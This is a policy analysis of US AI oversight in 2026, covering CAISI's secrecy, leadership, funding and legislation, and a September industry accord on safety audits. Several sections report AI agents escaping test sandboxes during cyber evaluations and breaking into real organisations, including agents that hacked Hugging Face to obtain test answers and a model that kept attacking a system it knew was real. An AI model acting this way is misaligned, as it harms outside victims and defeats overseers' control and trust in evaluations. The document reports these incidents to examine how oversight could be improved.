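A company approaching the frontier for the first time has the greatest need to know the rules in advance, even if officials could answer that most small companies have no model near the threshold and that the framework reportedly excludes open models. Officials could solve much of this problem without publishing anything, by briefing every American developer that asks. They would still have to decide who counts as a developer, and the more companies they briefed, the less reason they would have to keep the text from the public.

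Allied governments could make a similar complaint but have not done so publicly. The administration could tell them through diplomatic channels whether they qualify for early access, and may already have done so. The testers continued to cooperate after the reported instruction to CAISI, with a joint assessment of Kimi K3 six weeks later. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the assessment doesn't show when Britain will get access to an American one.

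### Members of Congress

The first congressional objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. On June 30, he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he was concerned about competitiveness. He argued that CAISI's public research helps American developers build better models and tests, and that its findings about DeepSeek's security flaws help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

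Budd's request doesn't conflict with keeping a benchmark classified. The later reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 partly meet it, but they don't provide the wider research on American models that he also had in mind.

In a letter dated August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators made a broader request, asking six senior officials for the public process and standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for each restriction and the names of the agencies responsible. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The next day, officials told companies that they would not publish the framework.

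The senators asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked how officials record the changes they request to a model, including informal requests backed by the prospect of an export control. Officials may need to act within hours in an emergency, which is a good reason not to require a hearing before every decision. But they could write standards for emergencies in advance, which the senators also requested.

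The senators argued that opaque restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that the stock of a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the Fable shutdown. They did not name the lab, but if it was Z.ai, which fits the description, its release of GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown could explain some of the rise. Their general point is still plausible, because a business that builds its product on a model has to consider whether the model might disappear without warning.

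Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objects to the security agencies controlling the process. Nolan reported her argument that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her objection therefore covers both the classified benchmark and the unpublished framework. A civilian agency wouldn't know everything the NSA knows about hacking, but it could run the review and ask the NSA for help, as CAISI does in its own testing.

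The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI in November, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

### Can the procedures be public if the benchmarks are classified?

The British institute has published much more about how it tests models, including American ones. One of its tests is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to break into and take over. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a network of about 20 computers and an attack with 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

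Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes published the limit on how much text the model could process and warned that the network had a deliberate way in and no active defenders. A security manager can learn from this that Kimi K3 threatens small, badly defended networks. The report does not include the steps of the attack, so it would not help someone carry one out.

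Publication also lets readers spot small inconsistencies. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report but 24% in the joint report about two weeks later. The joint report does not explain the difference, which could come from a change in the test setup. The difference hardly matters here, but a shift of that size near a secret threshold could determine whether a company faced a review.

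The British institute has also published embarrassing results. In August it disclosed that models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests in July. According to Nolan, it attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also admitted that it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

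This openness has not stopped companies from working with the institute. Transformer reported that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from CAISI. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, but there is no public evidence that the disclosures were the reason.

The comparison has limits because no American company faces a 30-day government window over its score on The Last Ones, so companies have less reason to game it. The NSA may also use hacking methods that it can't describe even in general terms. The British reports are good evidence that a government can publish the type of test, the conditions and the scores without publishing the tasks, but weaker evidence that it can safely publish a threshold.

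American agencies, including the NSA, have also published guidance on a closely related subject. On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies define an incident, recommend when to shut a system down, and advise companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

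Scale AI did something similar with DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI. It kept the test data private but disclosed the number of questions (600), the subjects they covered and how roughly 30 models had scored. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

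Officials could publish the framework's definitions, deadlines, responsible offices and appeal procedure, if it has one, without revealing any test questions. The threshold is harder to disclose, but they could describe it in words, for example as the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help, and keep the tasks and exact score secret. They could also release old tasks once ordinary models can solve them and patches exist for any flaws involved.

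Outsiders would still have to trust the NSA's scoring. The five senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. Experts with clearances could check the scoring and publish a short verdict. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI is working with OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems when the model or the benchmark must stay secret. Such methods could eventually let an outside tester confirm a score without seeing the classified questions or the company's weights.

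## Who runs the government's testing, and how independent is it?

When the government keeps its test results secret, outsiders have little to judge except the testers. CAISI has had three names in three years and has lacked a permanent director since July 2026. The White House has also become more involved in running it, and no statute prevents this.

### Three names since 2023

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, it was meant to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. Congress funds it but has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A commerce secretary can therefore rename it or change its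 mission without asking Congress.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and officials said it would now concentrate on innovation and standards. The center kept its testing agreements and still had no power over companies. Its work on risk now focused on "demonstrable risks", such as hostile actors using a model to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

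Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to put CAISI into law, said the center had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. That fairly describes the testing, but the center's purpose changed more. It is now supposed to promote American innovation, which gives it a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

The second renaming followed an order on the term "super intelligence" that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Only the name changed this time, since NIST still gives the center the same role in testing.

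CAISI had already lost influence to other agencies by then. The June order gave the NSA director the decision on covered models, and CAISI was not among the named participants when the White House launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, in July, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

### What $10 million buys

Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported on November 8 that this is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make the British budget around $80 million.

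If an experienced evaluator costs $250,000 a year with benefits, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers or new tests. CAISI manages partly because companies give it access to their models and other agencies lend it experts. The government therefore spends more on testing than CAISI's budget alone. But CAISI also depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests and on agencies with their own priorities.

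Testing has also become more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they look at every step. An agent that works for hours leaves a very long record to read, and testers have to run the same task several times to get a reliable score.

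CAISI has so little money that it has to choose between testing more models and testing a few thoroughly. It also has less to spend on retesting models after release.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. According to NDTV, reports at the time suggested that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court.

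Chris Fall replaced him the same month. Fall had spent most of his career in government science, including as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and had worked for three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He resigned in July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a department official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. If so, CAISI had a temporary director while the administration wrote the June order and shut down Fable 5.

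Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since then, while also running the rest of NIST. He had reportedly spent weeks looking at candidates for the permanent job by the time Fall left, and he was still filling in when the Associated Press published its story in November.

### The move toward the White House

In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the report is right, Cairncross already shared control of CAISI in June, when he and other officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

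The same report, from October 12, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a looser form of the same plan. By early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that the three had moved.

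An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one. A written order would name the person who can overrule CAISI's director and give Congress a record to ask about. Without one, a tester may not know whose instructions to follow, and outsiders can't tell who made a decision.

Officials then said on November 19 that Cairncross was leaving his job. Trump supported firing him because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the work, according to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. On November 25 the White House announced that it would reorganize its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026)).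 Cairncross's old office will become part of the new structure, but the White House gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

It isn't clear whether Davies will take over his role at CAISI. Kratsios, the remaining co-manager, told a House hearing in early 2026 that CAISI should focus on "what NIST is really good at", meaning technical standards. If Kratsios now has more say, CAISI could write more standards and test fewer models.

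The reorganization could also make some testing records unavailable to the public. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the National Security Council is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. People can still request CAISI's files while CAISI belongs to NIST, but they could not use the act to get the council's files on the same tests.

### The Super Intelligence Force

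On October 4, Trump announced another layer of coordination above the agencies. Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Susie Wiles held that job at the time, but Stephen Miller had replaced her by late November. The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Trump's post, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reprinted, does not mention CAISI or model testing. None of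 the four runs CAISI or NIST.

The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report is due around February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement. It is also expected to look at how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and at what agencies could do better with their existing powers. The Force has no powers or budget of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its members can still use the considerable powers of their own agencies.

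Stan reported that Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research nonprofit that also works with CAISI, over agents that escaped their testing environments. A company that wants to tell the Force about a similar incident has to consider that Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, could use the information in an enforcement case. Michael wrote the Pentagon memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party".

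Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence partly addresses the consumer protection concern, since the FTC is the main federal consumer protection agency. By early December, the Force's best-known work with companies was a December 3 meeting about carrying out the Accord.

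### Would CAISI be better off closer to the president?

Critics of the move fear that officials will alter CAISI's findings, or withhold them, to suit politics or the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such decisions. CAISI has not published a report devoted to an American model since the reported instruction in June, which is good evidence that officials are withholding findings. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

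Political pressure could also work against a company. This administration has been friendly to most of the industry but was in court against Anthropic for much of 2026, so officials could be tempted to exaggerate a flaw as well as hide one. That risk matters in the Fable 5 shutdown because the Commerce Department and Anthropic both cited CAISI's work to support their positions. CAISI could have cleared this up with a short public statement but has not published one.

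Supporters of the move expect it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because even independent tests do little good if the officials who decide on releases ignore them, and events in 2026 made that a serious concern. But the record so far does little to support their case. The White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle even though two White House officials had reportedly been co-managing it for about three months. Congress also decides how much money CAISI gets, so the White House can only request more.

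The Associated Press compared CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. That agency also belongs to a department under the president's control. Unlike CAISI, it has legal powers and duties and routinely publishes results for named products. This suggests that CAISI's position within the government matters less than whether it has to publish its results.

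Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led overseer, NDTV reported. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from the firms it regulates. Such a body could pay better salaries than a federal agency, and a president could not dismiss its director at will. But it would depend on the companies for its income and would still need the government's help with classified subjects.

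### Hiring from the companies under test

Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. CAISI needs their knowledge of how to get the best performance out of a model and where a company's own tests tend to be weak.

Someone who comes from a lab may also own its shares, have friends there or hope to go back. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, a conflict they can remove by selling the shares. Ethics rules also generally keep officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency gives permission. That works well for a junior evaluator but is awkward for a director, because CAISI has only a handful of testing partners. The rules do less to stop officials from going easy on a company they hope to work for next.

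If the reports about Burns are right, the objection to him had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with a conflict of interest he could have managed. Officials have not treated industry experience as disqualifying elsewhere. Trump's pick to lead CISA, for example, was a cybersecurity officer at Palantir, which sells software to the government. Burns's removal may also discourage other researchers from leaving a lab for CAISI, because they could lose the job over a dispute they have nothing to do with.

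Fall and Raman did not pose this problem, but neither came from a frontier lab. A director can manage without that background if the staff have it, so CAISI's ability to hire specialists becomes more important.

### What a statute would change

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced further than any other bill to establish CAISI in law. Obernolte introduced it on June 18, 2026, with one Democrat and three other Republicans (U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). It would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The right-hand column below follows the text prepared for the committee vote (House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026)).

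| | CAISI now | Under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A decision by the Commerce Department | A statute that expires after five years |
| Director | The Commerce Department appoints and removes | The same, with no fixed term |
| Annual funding | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Up to $20 million, if Congress appropriates it |
| Systems of most concern | No definition in law | CAISI must publish a definition within 180 days |
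| Publishing evaluations | At officials' discretion | The director may publish but does not have to |
| Information from companies | Protected by agreements and general law | Secret unless the company consents |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The public definition would not replace the NSA's classified threshold, but developers would at least know what one part of the government considers dangerous. The director would also get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These changes would provide much of the influence that supporters of the White House move want, without moving anyone out of NIST.

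The bill would do less for independence. Commerce could still dismiss a director after four days, and the White House could still borrow the staff. One clause requires publications to go through NIST's usual internal review, but only as far as the director considers this "practicable and appropriate". That review could make it harder for a political appointee to rewrite a finding. The House Science Committee added the clause after the June 16 version of its *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and also dropped a duty to publish the center's standards and guidelines. A fixed term for the director, or a duty to publish results once a model is on sale, would protect the testers better than anything in the current text.

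Another clause bars any government from regulating a company's related activities on the basis of what the company gives CAISI. Companies would probably share more with this assurance. But if CAISI learned from a company's own documents that a model was dangerous, officials might have to find other evidence before acting. The clause might also have complicated Lutnick's case against Fable 5, to the extent that the case relied on material from Anthropic.

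The bill lets the Commerce Department appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. The leading labs pay their best researchers far more than that. Fifteen people at the maximum salary would cost about $4.4 million, more than two-fifths of CAISI's current budget.

### Where the bills stand

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, but members were less united on funding. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, while an earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had authorized $100 million. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 experts. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian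 Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman suggested that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

By September 17 the bill had not reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The most opposed provision in the original draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. If that provision returns in a combined bill, members who support CAISI may vote against the whole package.

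In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26. It would also put CAISI into law, make it easier to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The audits are the closest either bill comes to addressing conflicts of interest among people on loan. An earlier version got through committee in 2024 but never became law.

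Both bills keep testing voluntary. Cantwell has since gone further, publishing principles on October 7 under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check the models continuously (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). A committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal. The principles contain no legislative text, so it isn't clear how much of the testing CAISI would do.

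Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to subpoena officials and question them under oath about who has been giving CAISI its instructions. They will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a law would need Trump's consent or many Republican votes. A modest bill has a fair chance of getting that support, since Kratsios has called putting CAISI into law an "important part" of the administration's AI agenda. Mandatory testing would be much harder to pass.

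## What did six companies sign in September 2026, and who checks it?

The leaders of six companies signed the Accord with Trump on September 29, 2026, promising to have outsiders check their companies' safety controls. Congress was still debating CAISI's future, and AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that summer. Each company chooses its own auditor, and no government agency supervises the process.

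### The break-ins of summer 2026

In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

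OpenAI had missed a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI did not confirm its role to Hugging Face until about ten days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

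OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest from April. It contacted them on July 27 and disclosed the break-ins on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organizations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed.

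The first three incidents had a more mundane cause than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, misunderstood each other about whether the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, so Claude mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches its developer's intentions. This explanation is weakest for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was a real system and kept attacking.

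Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’* says that Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. It cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the companies counted as an incident.

### When the government found out

OpenAI's and Anthropic's July statements describe how the companies contacted the affected organizations, but neither mentions telling the government. The best evidence that the government was told comes from a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In it, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation. It is unclear whether the briefing came before or after OpenAI's public announcement.

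A week after the announcement, Sam Altman was in Washington and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). He said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI and Anthropic both had testing agreements with CAISI, but the public doesn't know whether these require a company to report such an incident. Tech Policy Press argued that, under voluntary arrangements, developers largely decide what officials learn.

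Members of Congress had to ask OpenAI for the logs and a full timeline, including the date OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Their letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, set a deadline of August 24. OpenAI answered on August 31 and pointed to its own reports and to outside investigations. Casar called the answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy.

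In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. This prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first "action".

### The four layers

The Accord is one page long. Under the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

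1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls also have to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
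4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and other public companies have similar arrangements. The principle is that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work.

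The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" could matter a lot. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so a company with weak procedures could pass by following them. An evaluator tests the model or the defenses directly.

### What the layers would have required in the Hugging Face breach

A tool in OpenAI's internal controls detected the agents on June 27, but the controls then failed because staff let the test continue. The Accord requires controls to prevent unintended hacking as well as detect it. Its promise about hacking isn't clearly limited to training and deployment, so it may cover a test of a research prototype even if a company argues that such a test is neither.

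The internal team would have to find out why the alert did not stop the test and make sure the next alert does. At Anthropic, the equivalent team would have to check that a test environment was sealed before anyone used it. Anthropic acknowledged that such checks, and live monitoring of the test logs, might have prevented its incidents.

An external auditor would look through a sample of alerts and test records and ask what the company did about each one. Anthropic's fourth incident is good evidence that this would help. The company's own search missed the break-in. Anthropic said in a later assessment that it found the break-in while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to review the incidents.

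But outside firms can also cause problems. Irregular specialized in this kind of testing, but neither it nor Anthropic noticed that the environment was open to the internet. A company that hired the same firm to run and audit its tests would be asking that firm to report its own mistakes.

The board committee would have to ask whether managers had fixed the problem and press them if they had not. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, which did not prevent the breach but oversaw the review afterward. The Accord has no rule on when managers must inform directors or whether directors can stop a test. A committee could also be weak at a company with a dominant shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

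None of the four layers expressly requires a company to warn the victim or the government. The signatories accept that companies should resolve problems promptly, which could include a warning, but OpenAI could have had all four layers in place and still taken ten days to tell Hugging Face. In the Paris call of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give early warnings, but the US government did not sign the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

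### Who signed and who only attended

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several others attended the White House meeting without signing:

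- Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft
- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon
- Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD
- Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir

Zuckerberg wrote afterward that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment. Microsoft and Amazon, which both build their own models, did not sign, so his claim is true only if they don't count as major labs. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI and made the 2023 promises, so its absence doesn't mean it rejects cooperation with the government in general.

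Nvidia's signature is harder to interpret because the company mainly designs chips, while the Accord is about controls on a company's own models. The Accord does not commit Nvidia to check what its customers do with its chips.

Trump called the document "almost like a constitution". He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name any members or explain how it would work.

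### How the Accord differs from the 2023 promises

All the signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments, which sixteen companies eventually joined.

| | 2023 commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly public releases of models more powerful than earlier ones | Frontier models during training and deployment, with no definition of "frontier" |
| Outside testing | Outside experts help attack the model | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
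| Information for government | Companies "work toward" sharing information on risks | No provision |
| Publication | A report on each significant new release in scope | No provision |
| Enforcement | No penalty and no supervising agency | No penalty and no supervising agency |

The Accord improves on the 2023 text most in scope. It applies before release, so it can cover models like OpenAI's research prototype. Its specific promise about unintended hacking also fits the summer's incidents well. The 2023 text listed cyberattacks among the dangers to test for, but treated them as something a user might do with a model.

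The Accord also goes further on oversight inside the company. In July 2023, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that some of the promises involved third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Accord at least requires each company to find an auditor and put some of its directors in charge.

The Accord requires less openness than the 2023 promises did. Researchers who scored the 2023 promises relied entirely on what companies had published. A similar study of the Accord would be very difficult, because a company can keep every promise in it without publishing anything. The 2023 promises still nominally apply to the five companies that made both sets, but they cover reports on new models, not reports by auditors.

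### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord had no dates. On December 3, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House announced four deadlines. The wording differs from one to the next, as the quotations in CNA show:

| Date | What the companies are to do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | They "agreed to" do it |
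| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed to" do it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | They "committed to" it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | They "will aim to" do it |

The promise about the board is the weakest, because a company whose committee first met in March could still say it had aimed for January.

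The firmer promises also require less than they appear to. The White House did not announce a date for the first audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. By the same day, companies have to publish a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its quotations match the shorter ones from Reuters.) The controls have no common completion date.

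The order of the deadlines is a bit odd, since companies hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This could work if an auditor spends January learning how the company operates or helps spot gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor that helps write the standards will find it harder to criticize them later. The board committees are also supposed to review compliance by January 31, when few auditors are likely to have finished anything.

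The controls have to cover "critical areas", including cybersecurity and biosecurity, but the White House did not give a complete list. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. If they write their own, a company could make its audit easier by promising less.

Semafor still thought the meeting added heft to the Accord, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right, because it's hard to prove that a company lacks "robust" controls, but anyone can ask on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is.

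### Outside reviewers already at work

OpenAI and Anthropic had brought in outside reviewers before they signed. OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models had done on its own network and on other companies' systems. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to assess the models' behavior, and announced that both would publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. METR published its investigation on August 26.

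Publishing the terms is particularly useful because readers who know what the reviewers could see, and for how long, can judge how much to trust a reassuring finding.

Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts from its incidents and some access to the models involved. Reviewers can use the transcripts to follow what a model did at each step, and access to the model lets them rerun a situation to see if it does the same thing again.

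Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, where they could raise concerns sooner than a yearly auditor could. An evaluator working at OpenAI on the day of the June 27 alert, for example, could have questioned the decision to continue while there was still time to stop the agents, instead of reading about the alert in the fall. The evaluator would have needed to see alerts as they came in and know whom to call.

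Bank supervision is a partial precedent. Federal examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks, but they have the advantage of working for the government. An evaluator invited into an AI company can lose access after a disagreement. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are checking may also adopt the staff's views. A contract that lets the evaluator report directly to the board, and publish if the company ends the arrangement early, would help with the first problem and perhaps a little with the second.

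### Critics and defenders

Critics objected most often to the lack of penalties. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke complained of another closed-door meeting and of promises "made and broken in secret". Trump considered the lack of penalties a strength and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

The signatories did not claim that the Accord was enough by itself. At the White House, Zuckerberg called it "a start". In a post reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, he called it a "significant positive step" that should make people more confident that the labs' technology will work as intended. In the Accord's text, the companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Londoño (2026),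 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The December deadlines make it more plausible that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception. A company that claimed to have an independent auditor when it did not would be making a false statement of fact, which is much easier to prove than inadequate controls. The commission would still have to choose to bring a case, and a company that openly admitted missing a deadline would be hard to accuse of deception.

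Another objection is that the Accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. One company's auditor might spend months trying to get a model out of its test environment while another's might spend a week reviewing documents, and both companies could truthfully say they had passed an independent audit.

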